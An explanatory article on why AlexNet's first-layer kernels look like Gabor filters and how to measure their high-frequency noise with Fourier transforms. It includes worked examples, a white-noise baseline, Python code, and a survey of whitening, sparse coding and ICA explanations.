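# Gabor-like filters in AlexNet's first layer and what their high-frequency noise says about training

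## AlexNet's first layer, Gabor filters and spatial frequency

AlexNet is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto, and in 2012 it won ImageNet, a yearly image recognition contest, by a wide margin. Their paper includes a picture of the 96 kernels (or filters) in the network's first layer, each enlarged and shown as a coloured square. A kernel is a grid of weights, here 11 pixels on a side, that the layer slides over a photograph. Many of the squares show parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the edges, at various angles and spacings. Others show soft blobs of colour, and some just look blotchy. Some squares also have a fine grain, either over the stripes or filling the whole square.

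AlexNet learned these patterns, along with the rest of its roughly 60 million weights, from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of the 2012 paper with a new prologue, recall that most vision researchers of the time thought a vision system needed careful design by hand. They scaled and cropped the photographs to 256 × 256 pixels and subtracted the training set's average from each pixel, but did no other preprocessing. The version they entered in the 2012 ImageNet competition had a top-5 error of 15.3%, meaning that the right label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images. The runner-up's error was 26.2%. Convolutional networks are still a cornerstone of computer vision, alongside the newer vision transformers, according to *Convolutional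 Neural Networks*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning.

The first layer is a tiny part of the whole. Each kernel covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours (red, green and blue), which makes 363 weights, and 96 kernels make 34,848. The layer moves each kernel across the photograph in steps of 4 pixels, a distance called the stride, and so produces a grid of 55 × 55 responses per kernel, 290,400 in all. (The paper gives the input as 224 × 224 pixels, which doesn't quite work: 11-pixel kernels at a stride of 4 give 55 positions per side on an image 227 pixels wide. Later accounts usually correct the number.)

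### One response of one kernel

A convolutional layer places a kernel on a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products. It then moves the kernel one stride along and repeats the sum with the same weights. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in slides with the same title as their paper, describe this as every neuron applying the same localised, linear filter to its input.

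Take a kernel of 3 × 3 weights in a single colour, with −1, 2, −1 in every row. Suppose the patch under it contains a bright vertical line, so that every row of pixels reads 0.1, 0.9, 0.1. Each row contributes −0.1 + 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.6, and the three rows add up to 4.8. Other patches give quite different results:

| Patch under the kernel | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Bright vertical line in the middle column | 4.8 |
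| The same line, one pixel further left | −2.4 |
| Bright horizontal line in the middle row | 0 |
| Evenly bright patch | 0 |

This kernel therefore responds to thin vertical lines at one position and ignores uniform brightness. AlexNet next replaces every negative response with zero, so the line that is one pixel off produces zero. A real AlexNet kernel works the same way, with 363 products instead of nine, plus one constant that the network also learns.

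Among patches of equal overall contrast, a kernel responds most to the one that matches its pattern of weights, bright where they are positive and dark where they are negative. A picture of the kernel therefore shows what it responds to. This only works directly in the first layer, where a kernel has one weight per pixel per colour, so its weights convert straight into a small colour image. A kernel in AlexNet's second layer measures 5 × 5 × 48, and its 48 channels are the outputs of first-layer kernels, not colours. Fleuret, in *Looking at parameters*, a handout for a deep learning course, calls viewing kernels as images quite reasonable in the first layer and far less so afterwards. Researchers do study weights deeper in a network, but *Visualizing Weights*, an article in the journal Distill, describes the practice as quite uncommon.

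Even first-layer weights can be misleading when plotted. Because weights can be negative, the plotting software has to shift and stretch them into a displayable range, usually with mid-grey for zero. If it stretches each kernel separately, a kernel whose weights are all close to zero appears with as much contrast as a strong one. Its noise is then conspicuous, although the kernel may contribute almost nothing to the network's output.

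### The Gabor function

The striped kernels look like a known mathematical object. A Gabor function is a wave multiplied by a Gaussian bump (the bell curve), which leaves a patch of stripes that dies away on all sides. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, in *Convolutional Networks*, a chapter of their 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*, write the weight at the point $(x, y)$ as

$$w(x,y) = \alpha \, \exp\left(-\beta_x x'^2 - \beta_y y'^2\right) \cos(f x' + \phi)$$

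where

$$x' = (x - x_0)\cos\tau + (y - y_0)\sin\tau$$

$$y' = -(x - x_0)\sin\tau + (y - y_0)\cos\tau$$

The last two lines only shift and rotate the coordinates. The point $(x_0, y_0)$ is the centre of the patch, and $\tau$ is the angle of the direction in which brightness alternates, which is perpendicular to the stripes. In the first formula, $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, while $\beta_x$ and $\beta_y$ control how fast the patch fades across the stripes and along them (a larger $\beta$ means a smaller patch). The frequency $f$ sets how closely the stripes are spaced, with one full cycle of light and dark taking $2\pi/f$ pixels. The phase $\phi$ shifts the stripes sideways within the patch.

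Some numbers make this concrete. Put the centre in the middle of an 11-pixel kernel, let $\alpha = 1$, $\beta_x = \beta_y = 0.1$, $f = \pi/2$, and set $\phi$ and $\tau$ to zero. The middle row of weights is then

0, 0.20, 0, −0.67, 0, 1, 0, −0.67, 0, 0.20, 0

This is a bright bar with a dark bar on either side and a faint bright bar beyond each dark one. Changing $\phi$ to $\pi/2$ reduces the middle weight to zero, with 0.90 to its left and −0.90 to its right, which turns the kernel from a bar detector into an edge detector. With $f = 0$ and $\phi = 0$, the stripes disappear and leave only the bump, which is roughly the shape of the simplest blobs.

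The formula has eight adjustable numbers, while one colour channel of an AlexNet kernel has 121 weights, so a kernel can contain detail that the formula can't describe. The network's design doesn't force the weights to follow any formula, and the striped kernels are Gabor-like only to the extent that training made them so. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) fitted Gabor functions to the first-layer kernels of a different network, one with an extra filtering stage in front. Most of the kernels were Gabor-like, but some had more complex shapes that were neither plain bumps nor Gabor patches. A poor fit is therefore not enough to show that a kernel is noisy, because the kernel may have an orderly pattern of another kind.

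### The cells that prompted the comparison

The interest in stripes comes from neuroscience. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Round spots of light, which worked well on cells in the retina, produced little response in these neurons. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, describes how in 1958, after hours on one unresponsive cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the apparatus and the cell fired "like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint moving line that the edge of the slide cast on the retina, not to the dot.

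Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, then mapped such cells with small spots and slits of light. One cell responded strongly to a vertical slit 1° wide and 8° long. It did not respond to a horizontal slit in the same place or to a round spot covering its whole receptive field, the region in which light affects its firing. Three years later, Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, classed 233 of 303 cells as "simple". A simple cell has separate regions where light excites it and where light inhibits it. The effects of light add up within a region, the two kinds of region cancel each other, and a map of the regions is enough to predict the response to other shapes. The regions lie side by side with straight boundaries, and for cells with a narrow central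 strip, turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually cut the response sharply or abolished it. The count of 233 is somewhat uncertain because Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of those cells mainly with moving stimuli and were less sure how their regions were laid out.

In this description, a simple cell does approximately the sum from the table above, multiplying its inputs by positive weights in one strip and negative weights in the next, then adding the products. Goodfellow and colleagues rightly call this a cartoon of V1, but it explains why AlexNet's striped kernels immediately reminded people of the visual cortex. Gabor functions are part of the comparison because they also describe the measured weights of many simple cells.

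### Spatial frequency, the sampling limit and aliasing

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness alternates across an image, measured here in cycles per pixel. Finer detail has a higher spatial frequency. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, as in the Gabor example above, have a frequency of 1/4 = 0.25 cycles per pixel. Stripes that repeat every 10 pixels have a frequency of 0.1, so an 11-pixel kernel holds just over one cycle of them.

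Along a row or column of an image, the finest possible stripes alternate light and dark pixels. Each cycle takes 2 pixels, so the highest frequency is 0.5 cycles per pixel. A checkerboard reaches this limit in both directions at once, so its frequency along the diagonal is about 0.71 cycles per pixel. Some papers use radians, in which the limit along a row or column is $\pi$ per pixel.

When a camera or a program samples finer patterns too sparsely, they appear as coarser ones, an effect called aliasing. For example, a wave of 0.75 cycles per pixel, which is above the limit, has heights of 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, and so on at successive pixels. A wave of 0.25 cycles per pixel gives exactly the same values, so nobody can tell from the pixels alone which wave was there.

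AlexNet's first layer samples a second time because of its stride. The kernel covers every pixel, but the layer records a response only at every fourth position, so the grid of responses cannot represent patterns finer than one cycle per 8 pixels, or 0.125 cycles per pixel. If a photograph contains stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the response of a kernel that detects them also repeats every 5 pixels. Sampled every 4 pixels, before the layer sets negative values to zero, that response appears to repeat every 20 pixels. Many of the stripes that an 11-pixel kernel can detect are finer than 8 pixels per cycle, so aliasing in the responses is normal for this network.

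### Where fine detail could come from

A network learns its kernels by gradient descent. The training program runs a batch of photographs through the network, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. The weights start as random numbers, called the network's initialisation, so a picture of a first-layer kernel before training shows only speckle. Most training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights that don't help reduce the error drift towards zero.

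These ingredients suggest that grain in a finished kernel is speckle that never went away. *Cs231n Visualizing Convnets*, a set of notes from a Stanford course, gives a similar rule of thumb: well-trained networks usually have smooth filters, and noisy ones can mean that training was too short or that regularisation (the family of methods to which weight decay belongs) was too weak. The notes illustrate smooth filters with the first layer of a trained AlexNet. Some viewers find these kernels grainy even though they are a standard example of smooth ones, which is a good reason to measure the grain before explaining it.

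High-frequency energy is the share of a kernel's squared weights that belongs to waves above some stated frequency. High-frequency noise is the part of that energy that is spread irregularly over orientations, with no stripe or edge to account for it. A clean set of stripes repeating every 2.5 pixels has a frequency of 0.4 cycles per pixel, so almost all its energy is high-frequency, but none of it is noise. The difference is visible in a kernel's frequency spectrum, which records how much of each wave the kernel contains. *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (2022) describes the spectrum of a well-behaved, oriented kernel as roughly two bright spots placed symmetrically about the centre. Any grid of real numbers has this symmetry, but an oriented kernel's energy is concentrated in the two spots, while speckle has energy scattered all over the spectrum.

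People who don't distinguish fine stripes from irregular grain can reach opposite verdicts on the same kernel. *Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain* (2015) assumes that high frequencies in an image usually belong to noisy pixels, and infers that a filter tolerates noise better if it doesn't respond to them. But most of the fitted filters in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* had high frequencies, which the paper describes as useful for detecting thin boundaries. Both can be right, since a filter that detects a thin edge will also respond to some of the camera's noise. Neither point settles whether irregular grain in a kernel, as opposed to fine stripes, helps the network.

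Fine irregular detail in a kernel could be left over from training, such as initial speckle that later steps failed to remove. It could also come from fine structure and defects in the photographs, or from the network's layout, for instance the stride of 4 or the split across two graphics processors. Or the network may use the detail, in which case smoothing it away would reduce accuracy. These are all still hypotheses, as no published Fourier measurement appears to tie the grain in the original 96 kernels to any one fault in training. More than one could be true, since leftover speckle could turn out to be useful to later layers. The explanation may also differ between a striped kernel with a little grain on it and a kernel that is grain all over.

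## How to take the Fourier transform of a kernel and measure its noise

Once you have the weights, you can measure a kernel's high-frequency noise in a few lines of code. Choosing which weights to use is harder, because several different networks are called AlexNet and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same amount of noise.

### Which AlexNet

Most people who load AlexNet today get the copy that comes with PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. Its first layer has 64 kernels instead of 96, though they are the same size. PyTorch's documentation page, *AlexNet*, says the architecture differs slightly from the original and comes from a later paper, *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*. According to a reply in the forum thread *Does AlexNet Architecture match the paper definition?*, PyTorch took its version from an older library, Torch, which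 had followed Krizhevsky's code for a single graphics processor. The 96 kernels in the famous picture came from a network split across two processors.

The training also differed. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet* says the weights come from a "simplified training recipe" that closely reproduces the paper's results. "Results" here means accuracy, and two networks can be equally accurate with rather different kernels.

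Researchers also use the 64-kernel version. For example, *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) sorted the 64 kernels into six categories. In *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets*, Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022) trained a 64-kernel AlexNet with PyTorch's standard procedure but held back 100,000 training images for validation, so their weights aren't the ones PyTorch distributes. They point out that nobody can predict which of the 64 kernels will become oriented stripes, so a fair comparison between two versions has to use the whole sets rather than match kernel 17 in one with kernel 17 in the other.

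Caffe, an older library from Berkeley, has a copy of AlexNet with 96 first-layer kernels. Caffe's *BVLC AlexNet Model* describes it as a replication with two differences. The Berkeley team left out "relighting", the random changes that the Toronto group made to the colour and brightness of training images, and started some of the network's constants at 0.1 instead of 1. The weights come from training step 360,000, slightly after validation accuracy peaked at 57.258% at step 358,000. This copy is probably the best public stand-in for the original, but any fault in its kernels is evidence about the training in Berkeley rather than the original training in Toronto.

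The Computer History Museum released AlexNet's original source code in March 2025, after five years of negotiation with Google, which had bought the three researchers' company (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). Google's team also helped identify which of many versions was the one from 2012. The museum's GitHub page describes the release as the original 2012 code, and neither it nor Hsu's announcement mentions trained weights or training logs. The weights would be hard to overlook, since 60 million numbers at 4 bytes each take up about 240 megabytes. The source code should help someone retrain the network, but retraining produces new kernels. Unless the original weights turn up, the 96 kernels of 2012 appear to be available only as a picture in a paper.

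### What the display does to the grain

A picture of a kernel is a poor way to judge its noise, because the noise's visibility depends on how the plotting software maps weights to shades of grey. Suppose one kernel has weights between −0.3 and 0.3, another has weights between −0.02 and 0.02, and both contain noise of about 0.01. If the software plots both on one scale, from −0.3 to 0.3 in 256 shades, the noise spans about 4 shades and is almost invisible. If it scales each kernel separately to use all 256 shades, the noise still spans about 4 shades in the first kernel but 64 in the second.

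Caffe's example code, *filter visualization*, scales all the kernels in a layer together. It subtracts the layer's smallest weight from every weight, then divides by the largest result. Other plotting code scales each kernel separately, and captions don't always state which method the author used. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) shows only the filters with the highest variance, as its caption states, so the picture leaves out weak kernels, where speckle would be easiest to see.

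First-layer kernels differ a lot in how much they contribute. *Convergent Learning* (2015), which compared separately trained networks, found that the average output of the most active units was one or two orders of magnitude higher than that of the least active, depending on the layer. Differences in output don't necessarily match differences in weights. Photographs contain less energy at high frequencies, so a kernel for fine stripes can have large weights and still produce little output on average.

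The stretching doesn't affect the measurements below, provided it is the same for all three colours and doesn't clip extreme values. It multiplies every weight in a kernel by one number and adds another, and once the mean is subtracted, neither step changes the share of the kernel's energy at each frequency. A rough measurement from the published picture is therefore possible in principle, but I would not rely on it, because enlargement and image compression affect fine detail most.

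Any table of results should list each kernel's total squared weight beside its noise share, because the share alone doesn't show how strong the kernel is.

### From weights to a power spectrum

The calculation starts with colour. A grey photograph has equal red, green and blue values at each pixel, so a kernel's response to it depends only on the sum of the three colour weights there. This suggests replacing the red, green and blue weights $R$, $G$ and $B$ with one brightness component and two colour components:

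$$L = \frac{R+G+B}{\sqrt{3}}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{R-G}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad C_2 = \frac{R+G-2B}{\sqrt{6}}$$

$C_1$ contrasts red with green, and $C_2$ contrasts yellow (red plus green) with blue. The square roots keep the total energy the same. For example, the squares of the weights 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 add up to 0.11, and so do the squares of the new values, 0.17, 0.14 and 0.24.

Trained kernels tend to divide roughly along these lines. Torralba and Weiss trained small networks with 256 first-layer filters, also 11 × 11 pixels. They used contrastive learning, which needs no labels and trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. With colour photographs and simple alterations, each filter became a wave in just one of three channels, approximately grey, red-green and blue-yellow.

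Splitting a kernel into one brightness component and two colour components also makes speckle easier to find. If the speckle is independent in red, green and blue, each component receives a third of it, so an analysis of brightness alone misses two thirds. In a black-and-white striped kernel, the two colour components contain speckle but no stripes.

The next step is to subtract the mean from each component, so that a uniform offset doesn't dominate the plot. This changes little for a striped kernel but a lot for a blob. In the bump that the Gabor formula gives with $\beta_x = \beta_y = 0.1$ and no stripes, the mean accounts for 49% of the energy, so removing it roughly doubles the share at each remaining frequency. Blobs therefore measure as noisier than they would with the mean left in, which is a reason to record how much energy the subtraction removed.

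Then comes the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), which rewrites the 121 weights of one component as a sum of 121 waves:

$$W(u,v) = \sum_{x=0}^{10}\sum_{y=0}^{10} w(x,y)\, e^{-2\pi i (ux+vy)/11}, \qquad P(u,v) = \frac{|W(u,v)|^2}{121}$$

The whole numbers $u$ and $v$ run from −5 to 5 and count how many cycles of the wave fit across the kernel horizontally and vertically. Each pair $(u,v)$ is called a bin. The exponential is shorthand for a cosine wave and a sine wave. The formula multiplies each weight by the cosine wave's value at that position and adds up the products. It does the same with the sine wave, then squares the two totals, adds the squares and divides by 121. The result, $P(u,v)$, is the power of that wave. Dividing by 121 makes the powers in all the bins add up to the sum of the squared weights.

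On a plot with zero frequency in the centre, a bin's distance from the centre gives its spatial frequency, $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}/11$ cycles per pixel. Its direction from the centre is the direction in which the brightness alternates, so vertical stripes produce power to the left and right. Grouping the bins into rings around the centre shows power by frequency, and grouping them into wedges, with opposite wedges treated as one, shows power by orientation.

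Both plots should use the *average* power per bin. White noise has equal power at every frequency on average, but its total power per ring rises towards high frequencies because the outer rings contain more bins. A plot of total power by orientation would also make white noise look diagonal, because beyond about 0.5 cycles per pixel the grid has only the diagonal bins in its corners. Orientation is also very coarse near the centre, where the innermost ring has 8 bins and can distinguish only four orientations.

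### What eleven pixels can resolve

The DFT uses only waves that complete a whole number of cycles in 11 pixels along each axis. The available frequencies along an axis are therefore 0, 1/11, 2/11 and so on up to 5/11 (0.45) cycles per pixel. The earlier Gabor example has a frequency of 0.25, which falls between 2/11 (0.18) and 3/11 (0.27), so the DFT divides its energy between the two.

Many programs pad the kernel with zeros before the transform, which makes the plot much smoother. On a 44 × 44 grid, the frequency steps shrink from 1/11 to 1/44 cycles per pixel, and 0.25 becomes one of the available frequencies. The extra points make a peak easier to locate, but they only fill in a curve that the kernel's 121 weights already determined. If a kernel contained two sets of stripes at 0.25 and 0.30 cycles per pixel, they would merge into one peak with or without padding.

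*Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain* used padding to plot the responses of two standard edge detectors, each with nine weights, in high resolution. Such a plot is fine as long as readers don't treat its fine features as separate findings. The unpadded transform is better for counting energy, because padding makes neighbouring bins depend on one another and the counts below no longer apply.

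### Two spots or a diffuse spread

*On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* describes two bright spots in the spectrum of an oriented kernel. There are two because the DFT represents a cosine as an equal mixture of two waves with opposite frequencies. Endless cosine stripes would give two sharp points. Multiplying the stripes by a Gaussian bump spreads each point into a round spot, and the smaller the patch of stripes, the wider the spots.

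In the Gabor example, the two brightest bins hold 44% of the energy, and the 12 bins that make up the two spots hold 94%. White noise would put about 10% into any 12 bins chosen in advance. The contrast is also clear ring by ring:

| Frequency (cycles per pixel) | Bins | White noise | Gabor, stripes every 4 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the mean) | 1 | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| 0.09–0.13 | 8 | 6.6% | 0.3% |
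| 0.18–0.20 | 12 | 9.9% | 30.4% |
| 0.26–0.29 | 16 | 13.2% | 63.3% |
| 0.33–0.41 | 32 | 26.4% | 6.0% |
| 0.45–0.49 | 28 | 23.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.51–0.64 | 24 | 19.8% | under 0.01% |

White noise has equal power in every bin only on average, so the spectrum of a single noisy kernel is patchy. Torralba and Weiss cite a theorem that, for signals whose statistics are the same everywhere, the standard deviation of the power in almost any one bin approaches its mean as the signal grows. For white noise with a bell-curve distribution, the two are already equal at 11 pixels. Opposite bins always have equal power, so the kernel has 60 distinct waves apart from its mean, and the strongest typically has almost five times the average power. The brightest pair of spots in pure noise therefore typically holds about 8% of the energy. That is far below 44%, but it's enough to mislead someone who looks at a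 spectrum with the colours stretched.

An orderly kernel can have more or fewer than two spots in its Fourier transform. When Torralba and Weiss included left-right flips among the training augmentations, the filters became left-right symmetric. A symmetric kernel with slanted stripes also contains their mirror image, so it has four spots. A blob has one spot around the centre, or a ring if its mean is zero.

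### The white-noise baseline

White noise gives a baseline for judging whether a kernel's high-frequency energy is large. Of the 121 bins, 21 lie at or below 0.25 cycles per pixel and 100 lie above, so white noise has on average 100/121, or 83%, of its energy above 0.25. A single 11 × 11 sample of white noise will usually fall within about 5 percentage points of that.

White noise is a natural baseline because networks normally start with it. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (2025) measured the 3 × 3 kernels of VGG16, a later image network, with the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the DFT. The energy was spread evenly over all the components before training, but afterwards most of it was in the simplest ones, a uniform patch and a plain gradient. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured the energy profile of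 whole first layers and also found it roughly flat before training.

However, the 83% figure is a poor test for noise in a striped kernel, because the clean Gabor in the table already has 69% of its energy above 0.25. Adding enough speckle to make up 12% of the total energy raises that share to only 71%, a change too small to detect reliably in a real kernel.

A better approach is to look where the stripes are absent. The 52 bins at a radius of 5/11 or more contain almost none of this Gabor's energy, but white noise has 52/121, or 43%, of its energy there. Suppose these bins hold 5% of a kernel's energy. If all of that is white noise, there must be a matching amount in the other bins, hidden under the stripes, and the total is

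$$5\% \times \frac{121}{52} \approx 12\%$$

This is the noise floor estimate. Removing the mean empties one bin, so the strict factor is 120/52, but the estimate still rounds to 12%. For the Gabor example, 12% corresponds to speckle with a standard deviation of about 0.09 when the strongest weight is 1. A little under 10 of those 12 percentage points lie above 0.25 cycles per pixel. The remaining 61 points of the 71% come from the stripes.

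For one kernel, the estimate is fairly rough. The 52 bins form 26 matching pairs, so random variation gives the estimate a standard error of about 20% of its value. An estimate of 12% therefore has a one-standard-error range of roughly 9 to 14%. Pooling the three colour components reduces the error to about 11%, if the noise is independent and equally strong in all three. Averages over 64 or 96 kernels are much more precise, but they can hide whether the noise is spread across all the kernels or concentrated in a few.

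### When the estimate misleads

The calculation treats everything in the outer bins as white noise, so it overestimates the noise when a filter has fine stripes. If the same Gabor has stripes every 2.5 pixels instead of every 4, its spots sit partly in the outer bins. Those bins then hold 48% of the energy, and the formula gives a noise share of 111%. A share above 100% is clearly wrong, but with slightly coarser stripes the formula would give a wrong answer that looks plausible.

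Smooth kernels can also produce high noise estimates, because the DFT treats the kernel as one tile in an endless repeating pattern. If the left edge is dark and the right edge is bright, there is a sharp jump wherever two tiles meet. A kernel that gets brighter from left to right in equal steps contains no noise, yet 20% of its energy lies above 0.25 cycles per pixel and 5% lies in the outer bins. Its noise estimate is 12%, the same as for the speckled Gabor. Kernels whose stripes run up to the border have this problem to some degree.

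Fading the kernel out towards its borders before the transform reduces the jump, but it also widens the spots and discards information from the outer pixels, which is a serious loss in a kernel only 11 pixels wide. Using the median of the 52 outer bins instead of their mean works better for both fine stripes and border jumps, because they fill a few bins with a lot of power, which has little effect on the median. In white noise, the median power is about 0.69 times the mean (the natural logarithm of 2), so dividing the median by that factor puts the two estimates on the same scale. The median has more random variation, with a standard error of nearly 30% for one component instead of 20%.

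The median doesn't help when the noise itself isn't white. Suppose training or the photographs have smoothed the speckle, so that each weight resembles its neighbours. Averaging white noise along each axis with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and cutting an 11 × 11 patch from the result, gives a kernel that is entirely noise. Its outer bins hold only 3% of the energy, and the estimate is 7%. Here are the results for all six kernels, averaged over many random draws where there is noise:

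| Kernel | Energy above 0.25 | Energy in outer 52 bins | Noise estimate (mean) | Noise estimate (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White noise | 83% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Gabor, stripes every 4 pixels | 69% | 0.02% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| The same Gabor with 12% white noise | 71% | 5% | 12% | 12% |
| Gabor, stripes every 2.5 pixels | over 99.9% | 48% | 111% | under 0.1% |
| Smooth ramp from dark to bright | 20% | 5% | 12% | 0% |
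| Smoothed noise | 33% | 3% | 7% | 5% |

So a low estimate doesn't rule out smoother noise, which you can look for in the orientation plot. Smoothed noise has most of its energy near the centre, scattered over all directions, whereas a striped kernel has most of its energy in one direction. Because there are so few bins near the centre, you can judge this better from many kernels together than from any single one.

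The following Python code calculates these quantities for `K`, one colour component of one kernel:

```
import numpy as np

K = K - K.mean()
P = np.abs(np.fft.fft2(K))**2 / 121
k = np.round(np.fft.fftfreq(11) * 11)     # 0 to 5, then -5 to -1
r2 = k[:, None]**2 + k[None, :]**2        # squared distance from the centre

high = P[r2 > 2.75**2].sum() / P.sum()    # share above 0.25 cycles per pixel
outer = P[r2 >= 25]                       # the 52 outermost bins
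noise_mean = outer.mean() * 121 / P.sum()
noise_median = np.median(outer) / np.log(2) * 121 / P.sum()
```

If the two noise estimates differ widely, the kernel probably has fine stripes or a jump at its borders, so its spectrum is worth checking before reporting a noise value.

### Published spectra

No published spectrum of the original 96 kernels appears to exist. Leterme and colleagues come closest in two papers, which both print the 64 kernels of a PyTorch-style AlexNet beside their spectra. In their work on twin models, they wanted to separate oriented kernels from the rest, and they set aside 32 of the 64 channels as oriented based on their observations. They did not estimate a noise floor.

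*Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain* tested AlexNet's accuracy on noisy images, but the first-layer spectra it shows are from other networks. Some of these spectra are averages over a whole layer, which are of little use for finding noise in the kernels. The spectrum of a clean striped kernel has two spots, but their position differs between kernels, so averaging many spectra produces a broad spread that could be mistaken for noise.

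*Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) instead fitted a model of an oriented, striped filter to the kernels in every layer of AlexNet. The typical kernels it shows look much like their fits, and the fits seem to improve in deeper layers, so the first layer has some of the poorest. Noise would worsen a fit, but so would colour blobs or any other regular pattern the model can't describe, so the size of the misfit alone doesn't show whether a kernel is noisy.

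## Why trained first layers become Gabor-like

It is hard to call a kernel's fine detail a fault without knowing what a well-trained kernel should look like and why. Researchers have attributed the stripes to the statistics of photographs, the network's convolutional layout and gradient descent. These explanations conflict less than they seem to because they account for different features of the kernels. For instance, a theory can predict which frequencies a set of kernels covers without predicting that any single kernel will have stripes.

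### Whitening

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, which makes the pixel values highly redundant. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow suggested that the early stages of vision remove this redundancy. In 1990 Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich turned the idea into a rule about frequencies, which Chowers and Weiss summarise: a first layer should whiten the image, meaning that it should be least sensitive to the frequencies at which images vary most, so that all frequencies have equal power in its output.

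In typical photographs, a wave's amplitude is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. A wave of 0.05 cycles per pixel is therefore about eight times as strong as one of 0.4, so a whitening layer has to be about eight times as sensitive to the finer wave. At the finest scales this would mostly amplify noise, so Atick and Redlich applied the rule only where the image is much stronger than the noise. With that restriction, sensitivity rises with frequency, peaks and then falls.

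This doesn't yet explain stripes. Put the kernels in the rows of a matrix $W$, and let $C$ be the covariance matrix of image patches, which records how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together. The responses are white if $WCW^T = I$, meaning that they all have the same variance and no two are correlated. Now mix the kernels with any rotation $Q$:

$$(QW)\,C\,(QW)^T = Q\,(WCW^T)\,Q^T = QQ^T = I$$

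A random rotation can turn striped kernels into blotches, but the mixed kernels whiten the image just as well. Whitening determines how much energy the set of kernels has at each frequency, but not their shapes. A valid set could consist of waves that span the whole patch, or of small spots, each with a surround of the opposite sign.

### Sparse coding and independent components

To get Gabor-like shapes, a theory needs some further reason to prefer one rotation over the others. Bruno Olshausen and David Field supplied one in 1996 with sparse coding. Their method rebuilds each image patch $x$ as a weighted sum of learned patterns $\phi_i$, and chooses the patterns and the weights $a_i$ to minimise a cost such as

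$$\Big\| x - \sum_i a_i \phi_i \Big\|^2 + \mu \sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using patterns, and $\mu$ sets its strength. Keeping the total low therefore requires an accurate reconstruction from only a few patterns at a time. The motive is partly biological. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* explains that a few large responses to each stimulus would save energy.

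Bell and Sejnowski took a related route, also in 1996, with independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding filters whose outputs are as close to statistically independent as possible. For patches that are already white, this comes down to finding filters whose outputs are as far as possible from a bell curve. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, write the objective for one filter as

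$$w^* = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,G(w \cdot x)\,]$$

Here $w \cdot x$ is the filter's response to a patch and $G$ measures the departure from a bell curve. A classic choice is $G(s) = s^4 - 3$, whose average is the excess kurtosis. It is zero for a bell curve and positive when most responses are close to zero and a few are very large.

A simple calculation shows why this favours small filters. Suppose a small filter responds with +1 or −1 to the one patch in ten that contains a matching edge, and with zero to the rest. Its mean squared response and mean fourth power are both 0.1, so its kurtosis is 0.1 divided by 0.1², or 10. That is 7 more than a bell curve's kurtosis of 3. A wave that spans the whole patch combines contributions from many places. If it adds ten independent responses of this kind, the excess kurtosis falls to 0.7, because sums of independent quantities approach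 a bell curve. Orientation probably helps for a similar reason. A long, narrow filter collects contrast along one edge, while a round spot responds more weakly to edges of every orientation.

Experiments support this reasoning. Bell and Sejnowski compared ICA with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation among patches, and with another whitening method. On natural scenes, the ICA filters had more sparsely distributed outputs than the others and resembled the receptive fields of simple cells. The exact objective doesn't seem to matter much. *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* trained a different statistical model on whitened 14 × 14 pixel patches and obtained filters fairly similar to those of ICA.

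It is less clear how much an image code gains from oriented filters. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) reports that some earlier studies found the redundancy left after whitening insignificant, while others found that ICA more than doubled the gain. If the low estimates are right, efficiency is a weak reason for a visual system to have oriented filters, even though ICA reliably finds them.

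A bigger problem is that AlexNet was trained only to predict labels, not to have sparse or independent outputs. Ricci and colleagues looked for a connection by training their own AlexNet and two later networks, saving 50 snapshots of the weights. Early in training, the responses of the first-layer kernels to ImageNet patches had an excess kurtosis near zero. It rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then levelled off. Rough versions of the Gabor-like kernels appeared in AlexNet during this rise, and the rest of the training sharpened them. With 128 photographs per step, 10,000 steps is about one pass through ImageNet, so the basic shapes formed very early.

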